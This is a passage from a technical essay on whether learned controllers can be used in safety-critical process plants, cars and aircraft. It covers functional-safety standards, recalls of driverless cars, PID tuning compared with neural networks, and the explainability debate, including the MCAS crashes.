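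The successor, TS 22440, will turn the guidance into requirements. DIN's German project notice, *Artificial intelligence*, states that developers should use TS 22440 together with existing safety standards. The three parts of TS 22440 cover requirements, guidance and examples, and ISO registered all of them as committee drafts in February 2026 (ISO, 2026). Comments on the examples closed on 11 April, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft is an early stage, so publication may take some time.

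IEC 61508 itself is further along. Voting on part 1 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). BSI, Britain's standards body, has published the draft scopes of parts 1 and 3. The part 1 draft allows Class I software outright, and Class II software if it also meets TS 22440. The part 3 draft also includes Class III, so it was unclear at that stage how the standard would treat these hardest cases.

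If the final text keeps the Class II condition, the industry will have moved from advising against AI to accepting some uses of it when there is suitable evidence. Developers may still have to wait, because the new edition could appear before the specification it depends on. Plant owners have no new AI rules of their own yet, because the current IEC 61511 collection, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), still contains the 2016 edition of the main standard.

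### A learned controller on the ordinary loop

None of these restrictions applies to a controller that has no safety function. The draft scope of IEC 61508 excludes a system if it can meet the tolerable risk on its own and needs less than SIL 1 performance to do so. More commonly, a separate shutdown system carries the safety claim. A learned controller may then run the ordinary loop under these conditions:

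- The hazard study assumes that the controller may move any of its valves to the worst position at the worst time.
- The shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and means of stopping the process.
- The controller causes no more demands on that system than the study assumed.
- The shutdown limits still leave enough time to act when the controller runs the plant closer to them.

Yokkaichi broadly follows this arrangement, since its interlocks stayed active when the learned policy took over the valves. Premise 3 is therefore easier to satisfy in a process plant than in an aircraft, because the assessor can focus on a conventional shutdown system. If certification were the main obstacle, learned controllers should be common on ordinary loops. They are still rare, so plants must have other reasons for avoiding them.

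Management of change is the formal review that a hazardous plant carries out before it alters anything that could affect safety. American workplace rules require a written review of changes to process technology, equipment and procedures, except like-for-like replacements. Replacing a pump with one of the same specification is exempt, but replacing a PID loop with a neural network is not, and retraining that network probably isn't either. Daily retraining, as in the chiller trials, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The review can also extend to the shutdown system, where Lundteigen notes that changing a setpoint may require engineers to revisit the original hazard study.

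A controller that saves energy by holding a level just below its alarm limit may also set off the alarm at every small disturbance. A common industry guideline is that an operator can handle about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. Frequent nuisance alarms can make a plant less safe, because operators may learn to ignore alarms, and hazard studies often count on them to respond. Before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to HSE's investigation.

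An unnecessary shutdown, or trip, can also cost more than the controller saves. Suppose a learned controller saves €200,000 a year and each trip costs €500,000 in lost production. One extra trip every two and a half years cancels the saving. By the rule of three, the plant would need to run for seven and a half years without a trip caused by the controller to show with 95% confidence that such trips are less frequent than that. The shutdown system may keep everyone safe during those years, but the manager's budget still bears the cost of any trips. Restarting a plant also carries risks.

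These costs apply to any new controller and help explain why MPC also spread slowly. They are higher for learned controllers if the network needs regular retraining or its mistakes are hard to predict. Together, they explain why learned controllers are rare on ordinary loops better than the AI entry in IEC 61508 does, though how much each contributes is a guess.

### Faults and hazards without a fault in cars

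ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, deals with hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers score each hazard for severity (S, 1 to 3), exposure to the situation (E, 1 to 4) and controllability (C, 1 to 3, with 3 the hardest to control). The standard gives the resulting ASIL in a table, which reduces to a sum:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and less than 7 requires only ordinary quality management

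Suppose a fault makes a car drift out of its lane at speed. The crash could kill (S = 3), and driving at speed is common (E = 4). If an attentive driver could easily correct the steering (C = 1), the hazard is rated ASIL B. Without a driver, C rises to 3 and the same fault is rated ASIL D. A carmaker can therefore introduce a function under a driver's supervision with less evidence than a driverless taxi would need. Similarly, Collins could certify its altitude adviser at a low level because the pilot makes the decisions.

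In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) gave an early account of how machine learning conflicts with the standard. They noted that a training set is used in place of a specification but is always incomplete, and that many of the standard's recommended software techniques assume a programmer wrote the code. They also objected to end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands. Under ISO 26262, engineers divide a system into components with separate requirements, but an end-to-end network has no such divisions. They recommended widening the definition of a hazard to include harm that occurs without a malfunction.

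A camera network might fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky even when every chip works and the program runs as its developers intended. ISO 26262 is of little help here because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers look for triggering conditions, such as glare or an unusual road layout, that expose a weakness in the design. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road. They aim to reduce the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing is again limited, because developers can't count the scenarios that nobody has thought of.

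ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both kinds of analysis to AI components. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for the component, select and check its data, and assemble the evidence into an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is a publicly available specification, a preliminary document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (ISO/IEC/ITU, 2026) lists February 2026 proposals for two new parts, one on concepts and one on general requirements. In the seven years between the paper by Salay and colleagues and this specification, carmakers put a great deal of learned software on the road.

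### Self-certification and type approval

They could do so because American law does not require carmakers to follow any of these ISO standards. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, which mostly cover physical equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA, the federal regulator, does not approve vehicles before sale, but it can test them afterwards, investigate incidents and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. States decide who may drive on their roads, and California requires a separate permit to test or operate driverless cars.

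In Europe, a manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national authority, which must approve it under detailed regulations before it can be sold. Many of these regulations come from a United Nations forum in Geneva. The regulations were written for cars with drivers, so a driverless car could fail to qualify because no regulation described it. Since 2022 the EU has allowed driverless vehicles to be approved, but at first only for production in limited numbers.

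The UN forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The two texts took two years of intensive drafting (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*). One, UN Regulation 185, sets approval requirements for countries that use type approval. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to the vehicle-rules tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other, a Global Technical Regulation, contains similar requirements that countries with other systems, including the United States, can write into national law.

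According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the second text requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding and controlling risks. The manufacturer must test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release. It must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system can safely handle the whole driving task. None of this requires tracing a requirement to a network's weights, so a learned system can in principle qualify.

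It is too early to tell how strictly authorities will judge these arguments. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Older rules also need revision, and by June 2026 expert groups had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 of them, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

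### Waymo, Tesla and regulation after the fact

Driverless cars are the clearest case of a safety-critical industry adopting learned components at scale. Waymo's cars use neural networks to identify objects from camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data, to predict how other road users will move, and increasingly to plan the car's own path. Separate software checks the planned path before the car follows it. Tesla has gone further towards end-to-end learning, announcing in 2024 that a single network trained on video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. The version it sells to owners requires a driver to supervise. In both companies' cars, conventional controllers still turn the chosen path into steering and braking.

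American regulators mostly respond to this software after something has gone wrong. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. This hazard comes from foreseeable misuse and can arise even when every part works. Tesla tried to fix the problem with a software update, and four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

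Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones followed a similar course. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that closed freeway ramps. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in June 2026 as a result, as Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. On 5 November, three Waymos entered another construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

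California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the order covered the company's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing. According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective action. The DMV also cited the car that tried to pass police who were slowing traffic.

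Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. This was the second such halt in California that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

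Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. At the end of the month, one of the faults still had no fix.

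The DMV acted six days after the Route 101 incident, and it could restrict driving on one kind of road without stopping the city service. This speed and precision make it less risky to allow a system whose rare failures nobody can rule out beforehand. But the June recall did not prevent the November incident, and each time there were people on the road who had never agreed to be in a test. Regulation after the fact works best when near misses give warning before anyone dies, and offers much less protection against a fault that first shows up in a fatal crash or affects thousands of cars on the same day.

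### How much the approval regime explains

Approval rules may explain why cars adopted learned software quickly and aviation moved slowly, since American carmakers didn't need permission and aircraft manufacturers did. If those rules were the main cause, learned software should be common wherever nobody has to approve it and rare wherever somebody does.

| Function | Outside approval before use | Learned software in service |
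|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, US cars | No | Widespread |
| Engine and brake loops, US cars | No | Rare |
| Ordinary loops, process plants | Usually no | Rare |
| Driverless taxis, California | State permit | Thousands of cars nationally |
| Flight control, airliners | Yes | None |

Only the first and last rows fit. The self-certification rules that let carmakers use a neural network to recognise pedestrians would also let them put one in the brake loop, but they have little reason to, because conventional brake control works well and engineers understand it. Hand-written rules work no better for recognising pedestrians than for recognising runways, so a company that wanted machine vision in a car had to use learning. Most loops in process plants, like the brake loop, offer little reason to use learning, though the Yokkaichi column was an exception.

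California's permit system is also evidence against the simple claim that requiring prior approval keeps learned controllers out. Waymo needed official permission and still built a large service, and Apollo Go expanded in Wuhan under local permits. The approver's requirements seem to matter more than whether approval comes first. California can grant permission for certain roads and withdraw it within days. Aviation authorities require evidence about a network's design that no developer can yet supply at DAL A, and suspending approval after the first accident would be too late to protect the passengers on that flight.

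The approval regime has probably had more influence on how quickly learned controllers are adopted within a given job. American companies ran driverless taxis for years before the UN rules existed, and Waymo's injury record comes from miles that a stricter regime might not have allowed. Europe's slower start fits this explanation, although Europe also had fewer companies with the money and technology to run such a service. If several manufacturers obtain approval under Regulation 185, rapid growth in European driverless fleets would strengthen the case that the old rules slowed adoption, while continued small fleets would suggest that cost and technology were the main obstacles.

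## Tunability: whether engineers can adjust the controller themselves

Even where nobody has to approve a controller, someone has to keep it working while pumps wear, valves stick and raw materials change. Premise 4 is that the people who run a learned controller can adjust it and understand it. Adjusting is the subject here, and a controller is tunable if it meets three conditions:

- It has few settings.
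- Engineers know in which direction each setting changes the controller's behaviour.
- They can change the settings on site without redesigning the controller.

Tunability is different from explainability. If a factory seals a thermostat at 20 °C, anyone can explain how it works, but nobody in the building can adjust it. The learned chiller controller that Luo and colleagues tested is closer to being adjustable but hard to explain. An engineer with access to α, the number that penalises uncertain predictions, could raise it to make the system more cautious without knowing why the networks predicted a particular energy use.

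### One number in a PID loop

Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, reduce tuning to one choice. The engineer first moves the valve a little and records the result as three numbers. The process gain k is how far the measurement finally moves for each unit of valve movement. The delay θ is how long nothing happens, and the time constant τ is roughly how long the measurement then takes to cover two-thirds of the distance. The engineer chooses a response time, τc, and the rule gives the settings for a controller with proportional and integral terms:

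Kp = τ / (k · (τc + θ))

Ki = Kp / τI, where τI is the smaller of τ and 4(τc + θ)

For example, one extra percentage point of valve opening on a steam heater might eventually add 2 °C, with a time constant of 10 minutes and a delay of 2 minutes. Choosing a response time of 2 minutes gives a proportional gain of Kp = 10 / (2 × 4) = 1.25, while choosing 6 minutes gives Kp = 10 / (2 × 8) = 0.625. The integral time τI is 10 minutes in both cases.

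The gain margin is the factor by which the process gain can grow before the loop becomes unstable. For this heater it equals π(τc + θ)/(2θ). The table also shows how long the delay can get before the loop becomes unstable, and the accumulated error after a disturbance that takes five extra points of valve opening to correct.

| | Response time 2 min | Response time 6 min |
|---|---|---|
| Controller gain (points per °C) | 1.25 | 0.625 |
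| Gain margin | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Longest tolerable delay | 6.3 min | 12.6 min |
| Accumulated error (°C × minutes) | 40 | 80 |

The engineer slowed the loop by changing one number, and knows that this doubled the gain margin but also lets twice as much error build up.

The engineer can also use the rule to find a reasonable range for the response time. Skogestad and Grimholt recommend a response time no shorter than the delay, here 2 minutes. The minimum gain sets the longest response time, and it equals the valve movement needed to correct the worst disturbance divided by the largest acceptable error. If the correction takes five points of valve movement and the temperature may stray by 8 °C, the minimum gain is 0.625, which corresponds to a response time of 6 minutes. Within that range, the choice depends on the loop's purpose. A fast response suits a temperature close to its limit because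 it reduces the back-off, while a slow one suits a tank level that can drift harmlessly.

This simple rule sacrifices little performance, except on processes that are almost entirely delay. Skogestad and Grimholt compared it with the best settings a computer could find at the same robustness, and on other processes its error was within about 10% of the best.

### The same request to a neural network

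Suppose a neural network runs the heater instead, and its valve movements are upsetting the unit next door. The shift supervisor asks for gentler control. No single weight in the network sets how gentle it is, so the developer has to go back to the reward, which might be

reward = −(|e| + λ · (Δu)²)

where e is the temperature error and Δu is the change in valve position at each step. Raising λ makes large valve movements more costly, so the direction of the effect is known, at least on average. The size is not. No formula converts λ into a response time or a gain margin, so the developer picks a value, retrains the network, examines the result and perhaps tries again. After retraining, the plant has to repeat its tests and probably its management-of-change review.

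The developer also needs a simulator that matches the plant's current condition. Drawing on the experience of the automation company Honeywell around 2000, Desborough and Miller reported in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* that dynamic models existed for far less than 1% of the processes under basic control. The engineering work alone cost $250 to $1,000 for a model with one input and one output, and the tests needed to build it disturbed production. A plant with thousands of loops had little reason to pay for models it would rarely use.

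Staff can make some changes without retraining. They can move the setpoint if the network takes it as an input, and tighten limits on the valve, like the rule-based limits at Yokkaichi. But a new limit on how fast the valve moves also changes the process the network controls. The learned drone controller that Kunapuli and colleagues tested performed much worse with unfamiliar motor limits and delays.

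### Who does the adjusting

According to Desborough and Miller, a large continuous plant has between 500 and 5,000 basic controllers. A control engineer typically looks after 200 to 400 of them, along with alarms, displays and any advanced control, and many plants have no dedicated control engineer. Operators use the controllers daily, changing setpoints, switching loops between automatic and manual, and altering the limits of an MPC. Instrument technicians repair the valves and sensors.

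Engineers need to adjust controllers after ordinary events, such as a refinery switching from heavy to light crude oil. Even furnaces built to the same design behave slightly differently, so engineers tune the controllers on each one separately. A network trained on one furnace might likewise need more training to control another of the same design.

Engineers at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland fixed a control problem by adjusting parts of the system. In 1998 the refinery upgraded the MPC on its hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, but kept the old models. The feed and the product targets then shifted, and reactor temperatures began to oscillate. The MPC was often stuck at its limits, and a program that maximised feed could not run safely. The site wanted to avoid the cost and delay of a full redesign. With a consultant's help and a systematic check of the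 loops, it found four badly tuned PID controllers. Engineers retuned them, updated a few of the MPC's models and changed some temperature limits. They could then switch on the feed program, and throughput rose. If one large neural network had controlled the whole unit, they would have had no separate loops to retune.

In cars, most tuning takes place before sale. An engine computer stores tables called maps. One map, for example, gives the spark timing for each combination of engine speed and load. Calibration engineers fill in the maps by running engines on test benches and driving prototypes in heat, in cold and at altitude. If an engine knocks (burns its fuel too abruptly) at low speed and high load, an engineer can delay the spark in the few cells that cover that condition. The computer interpolates only between neighbouring cells, so the change has no effect at motorway speed.

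Engine maps only loosely meet the first condition of tunability, because together they may hold thousands of values. Engineers can still manage them because each value has a physical meaning and affects the engine only near one operating point. A neural network could store the same relationship in fewer numbers, but retraining it to fix the knock could shift the timing elsewhere. Learning can also help with calibration. Engineers fit statistical models to bench measurements, use them to propose values for the map, and check the proposals on a real engine before the car ships with an ordinary table.

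An aircraft manufacturer's engineers set the flight-control gains during development, and certification covers those gains, so airlines don't retune them between flights. Tunability therefore matters to an aircraft's designers but is a weak reason for an airline to object to a frozen network. It matters most in process plants, where conditions change and the owner's staff are expected to adjust the controllers.

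### How many loops are badly tuned or in manual

Although engineers value tunability highly, many do not keep their loops well tuned. Desborough and Miller report that Honeywell classified 26,000 PID controllers from many industries around 2000. It rated 16% excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The remaining 36% were "open loop", meaning that for more than 30% of the time they were in manual or their output was stuck at a limit. Some of these were meant to be off, such as controllers used only during start-up.

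More recent figures look better. Nash (2020), president of the monitoring company Control Station, analysed data from 116 plants. About 14% of controllers spent most of their time outside their normal mode, and another 5% did so occasionally. About 20% needed tuning, and a further 25% had only fair settings. The improvement since 2000 is probably smaller than it looks, because Honeywell's category also counted outputs stuck at a limit. Control Station's customers may also look after their loops better than other plants do, because they chose to pay for monitoring.

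Problems persist even among such customers. *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line* (Rice, 2026) describes data, also from Control Station, on nearly 200 plants. Loops that staff believed were working well were often in the wrong mode, stuck at a limit or failing to follow their setpoints.

These surveys count badly tuned loops but do not record how often anyone retunes a loop. The nearest evidence is a claim in Siemens marketing material, citing unnamed studies, that a quarter of loops still have the settings they were given at commissioning. The ability to retune those loops has so far gone unused. Some may never have needed retuning, but the surveys suggest that many plants lack the time to do it. A learned controller that kept working for years, like the one at Yokkaichi, might suit such a plant better than a PID loop that nobody maintains.

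### Why operators switch controllers off

Switching to manual is the one adjustment every operator can make. AIChE advises engineers looking for faulty loops to start with those that are always in manual, because operators soon lose patience with a controller that works badly. Nash adds that operators also tend to take over when a critical or dangerous loop is running close to a limit, or when the production rate has changed a lot and nobody has adjusted the controller to match. Operators often told him they felt safer when they were in control themselves.

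If operators switch off a learned controller whenever the process approaches a limit, the plant loses much of the financial benefit, because much of the money comes from running close to limits. A trial that measures savings only while the controller is on will then overstate what the plant will earn.

Operators have already treated MPC this way. Desborough and Miller report that as many as 30% of MPC controllers were out of use, and that operators had narrowed the limits on the process and the controller's moves so tightly on a similar number that they did almost nothing. The figures are old and come from a vendor, but MPC has explicit models and limits that staff could change, so giving operators settings does not guarantee that they will keep a controller running. Honeywell's customers usually blamed MPC problems on difficulty of operation rather than poor models or tuning, and Desborough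 and Miller recommend better displays, training and diagnostics.

Engineers may prefer PID partly because it takes less work to install, not only because they can adjust it. It comes already programmed in every control system, and Desborough and Miller estimate that installing another feedback method could take up to 100 times the effort.

### Learning that leaves something to adjust

Researchers have tried to keep the benefits of learning while giving engineers settings they recognise. The simplest way is to let reinforcement learning choose the gains of an ordinary PID controller. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, using a real two-tank rig in which a pump lifts water from a lower tank to an upper one. The policy had only four adjustable numbers: the three PID gains and a fourth that curbs the build-up of the integral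 term when the pump reaches its limit. A separate neural network, running on a desktop computer, used the results to estimate how changing these numbers would affect the long-term reward, but it did not control the pump directly.

The algorithm learned directly on the rig, without a simulator. Each trial was a step change in the water level that lasted about four minutes, and performance levelled off after about ten trials, or 40 minutes. If tracking became too poor, the system could return to a set of gains known to be stable. The team compared the results with Skogestad's rule and with Honeywell's commercial autotuner.

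| | Learned gains (average of three runs) | Skogestad's rule | Autotuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated error (scaled) | 39.3 | 47.7 | 54.1 |
| Overshoot | 6.4% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Settling time | 127 s | 215 s | 160 s |

The learned gains did best on all three measures, though the rule's settings left slightly more safety margin. The autotuner needed only about 10 minutes. All three methods produce an ordinary PID controller, so an engineer can read the final gains, check that the loop is stable and change the gains by hand.

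The choice of reward also had a large effect in the experiment. The team trained two controllers from the same starting gains, one to reduce the absolute error and the other to reduce the squared error. In later robustness tests, the average overshoot was 11% for the first and 23% for the second. Someone still has to choose the reward, and Lawrence and colleagues say it is still unclear how to reconfigure the algorithm systematically when it fails to learn.

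This approach gives up the flexibility of a network. The result can be no better than the best fixed PID controller, so it would not help on a process that PID cannot handle. Trying out gains on a live plant can also make it unstable. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu, 2021) addresses that risk with a supervisor program that restores a cautious PID controller as soon as the running error exceeds a benchmark. The supervisor kept the loop stable throughout training, but only in simulation.

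Bloor and colleagues kept more of the network in their 2024 study of a simulated reactor. Their network reads recent measurements and setpoints and outputs new PID gains at every step, and a PID layer uses those gains to calculate the control moves. This is gain scheduling with a learned schedule. On a test that included one setpoint outside the training range, the combined controller scored −1.33, where zero would be perfect. A fixed PID controller scored −1.77, and a network without the PID layer scored −2.08. The team concedes that the advantage over fixed PID is marginal and could be due to how the fixed controller was tuned.

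They then moved the reactor to a region where extra heat stops increasing the yield and begins to destroy the product. The correct gain there is much smaller and may change sign. Both the fixed PID controller and the combined one kept their gains too high and became unstable. After the team retrained the network with examples from that region, it stabilised the reactor.

When a network chooses a controller's gains, an engineer can watch them change and narrow their allowed range, but no longer sets them. The usual stability calculation assumes fixed gains, so it does not cover a controller that changes them every few seconds. When the reactor went unstable, the remedy was to retrain the network, which a tunable controller is supposed to make unnecessary.

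A preference-conditioned policy offers a setting without using PID at all. The developer gives the network an extra input, w, between 0 and 1, and trains it on a reward such as

reward = −(w · |e| + (1 − w) · (Δu)²)

with a different value of w in each training run. One network thereby learns a range of behaviours, from gentle at low w to aggressive at high w. In service the operator turns w like a dial, and nobody has to retrain anything. This meets the conditions of having few settings and being adjustable on site.

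It meets the remaining condition only loosely, because training encourages the network to become gentler as w falls but does not guarantee this in every situation, and w does not translate into a gain margin. The dial also leaves less test evidence for each setting. Suppose it has 11 positions and the controller runs for 33,000 hours without a failure, divided equally among them. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 11,000 hours for the whole record, but one in 1,000 hours for any single position. The operator also cannot ask for anything the developer left out of the reward, such as sparing one worn valve.

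Few of these ideas have been used outside the laboratory. A 2024 survey by Lawrence and colleagues found few trials of reinforcement learning on physical process equipment, and those mostly concerned PID tuning or small systems. Software that proposes settings may spread sooner. Emerson already sells the *Ovation AI Loop Performance Monitor Agent*, which suggests PID adjustments, with cautions, for an engineer to review. Control Engineering's *Performance monitoring and tuning controllers* notes that many practitioners and plant managers do not trust controllers that tune themselves, an old objection that is answered by leaving the decision to a person.

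### The hazard of letting people tune

Staff who can change a controller's settings can also get them wrong, which they can't do with a frozen network. On the steam heater, the loop becomes unstable at a controller gain of about 3.9, so an operator who typed 4 where the rule gives 1.25 would make the temperature swing more and more widely.

Even a sensible tuning change can cause trouble later. Desborough and Miller describe a typical case in which a night operator raises a controller's gain to increase production while the cooling water is cold. Nobody tells the day operator, who is trying to save energy and now gets repeated alarms from the same loop. The day operator switches the loop to manual, wastes some energy and spends the shift correcting it by hand.

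Retuning can also hide a mechanical fault. At one site, an environmental team tightened the packing around leaking valves. Weeks later the valves were sticking and the loops were oscillating, so the control engineer had a technician loosen the packing. Slowing the controllers instead might have reduced the oscillation but left the valves sticking. Honeywell's customers said tuning solved only a small proportion of their control problems.

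Mistuning is a real risk of tunability, but it does not make a controller with no settings safer overall. An operator who dislikes how a frozen network behaves can still switch it off, and operators make errors under manual control too. A plant can reduce the risk of mistuning by limiting the setting instead of removing it. On the heater, for example, operators could set the response time anywhere from 2 to 6 minutes, but would need an engineer's approval to go outside that range. Every change would be logged for the next shift. If the three measured numbers are still accurate, every setting in the range has a gain margin of at least 3.1. A developer could put similar limits on a learned controller's preference dial, but would have to test whether the allowed settings are stable, which the PID engineer can calculate.

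## Explainability: who needs an explanation and for what

A preference dial would let an operator make a learned controller gentler, but it would not show why the controller had just closed a valve. Premise 4 also requires that the people who run a controller can understand it, and critics of neural networks often treat failure to meet this requirement as the decisive objection. The strength of that objection depends on who needs the explanation and what they will do with it.

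### Developers, operators and accident investigators

In its 2024 guidance, EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an AI application produces its results. The information must also have the right level of detail and arrive at the right time.

The agency distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operation explainability serves engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want details of how the model works internally. Operational explainability serves the end user, such as a pilot, who needs a short explanation that fits the task. Investigators deserve a separate row here because they ask about a single event rather than the whole model, as developers do.

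| User | Question | What the explanation must let them do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer or assessor | How does the controller behave across its design domain? | Link inputs to outputs, find areas of poor performance, rule out unintended behaviour |
| Operator | Is this action right? | Accept it, or take over in time |
| Accident investigator | What happened on this occasion? | Reconstruct the inputs, outputs and exchanges with the crew in order, and identify unexpected behaviour |

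How much explanation an operator can use depends on the time available. EASA says, for example, that a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear should tell the crew before doing so, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. The agency sees no benefit in a real-time explanation during an emergency. The learned tokamak controller issued commands 10,000 times a second, so nobody could have reviewed an explanation for each one. Operators of fast controllers can still use warnings that conditions have left the design domain or that the system's confidence is low, and EASA asks developers to provide both.

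For accident investigators, EASA wants a record of the system's inputs and outputs, stored on aircraft in crash-resistant memory. If the network was frozen, an investigator can also replay the event by feeding the recorded inputs to the same version, then changing them one at a time. Suppose the network closed a valve after a false pressure reading, but keeps it open in the replay when given the correct pressure. The investigator then knows that the false reading contributed to the closure, without having to understand the network's weights. The chiller controller's networks were retrained daily, so replaying its decisions would have required archiving each day's networks.

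### The argument from unreadable to unsafe

The argument that safety requires explanation makes three claims:

- Engineers find dangerous faults by understanding the design.
- They can understand a design only if they can read it.
- Nobody can read a neural network.

If all three are true, engineers cannot find the dangerous faults in a network, and should not use one where such faults could kill.

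The conclusion follows only if understanding is the sole way to find faults, and engineers also find them by testing. But Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) point out in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* that complex industrial tasks can almost never be tested completely. Someone who reads a design may notice a fault that no test triggered. The argument therefore gets stronger as the permitted failure rate falls.

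Engineers can sometimes understand a controller without a readable design, by varying its inputs and plotting its output. If it has two inputs, they can draw its entire behaviour as a surface, but with 20 they can plot only a few slices. Nobody can read a large neural network, but some learned controllers are not neural networks.

### MCAS, a readable rule that failed

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high, as Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. In simplified form, the rule was:

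if the angle of attack is too high and the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, then trim the nose down

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. MCAS involved no learning, and an engineer could understand its rule in seconds.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. According to the Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), MCAS had relied on a single faulty sensor, and nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed the single sensor among nine contributing factors. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, after MCAS again pushed the nose down in response to a false reading.

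The crashes show that a readable design can still be dangerous. Anyone who studied MCAS could have seen that one bad sensor would trigger it. The mistake was in predicting what would happen next. Albright (2019) notes in *Case Study Lion Air 610* that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would treat a malfunction proved wrong.

However, the MCAS crashes don't contradict the argument for explanation, which is that a safe design must be readable, not that every readable design is safe. Nor do they favour neural networks, since a network that relied on the same sensor would have had the same weakness. Readability also helped after the crashes, because engineers could see which part of the rule to change.

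MCAS is most useful as an example of what operators need explained. Its developers could explain it fully, but the pilots lacked the explanation they needed. A crew that knew a neural network's purpose, the limits of its authority and how to switch it off might cope better with it than with a simple rule they had never been told about.

### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. They began using lithium to stabilise mood before they had good theories about it, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials and experience justified the use of both drugs. Critics of explainability requirements cite such cases to argue that rigorous tests are often more reliable than theories about why a treatment works (quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*,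 2025).

Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and retinol supplements early because people who took them had more lung cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

Medicine is therefore a counterexample to the claim that safety depends on understanding. But the comparison with control is limited, because controllers must fail far more rarely than drugs. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the rule of three puts the rate of that side effect below about one in 1,000. That may be good enough for a drug that treats a serious illness, since going untreated is also risky, but it is far short of aviation's target of less than one catastrophic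 failure per billion flight hours.

Operating conditions are another difference. The same article quotes a rebuttal that drug results are often said to carry over from trials to ordinary use, while a learned model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the patient data there differ. A controller can likewise encounter worn pumps and new raw materials after its trial.

Medicine doesn't treat all its tools like drugs. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to control the ways they can fail. A plant controller is more like a radiography machine than a drug, since staff must run it and step in when it goes wrong.

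Cinà and colleagues also argue that developers don't have to choose between trials and explanations. Developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before paying for a trial. ENEOS did something similar at Yokkaichi, where engineers retrained the policy when they could not explain its behaviour.

### Rudin's case for readable models

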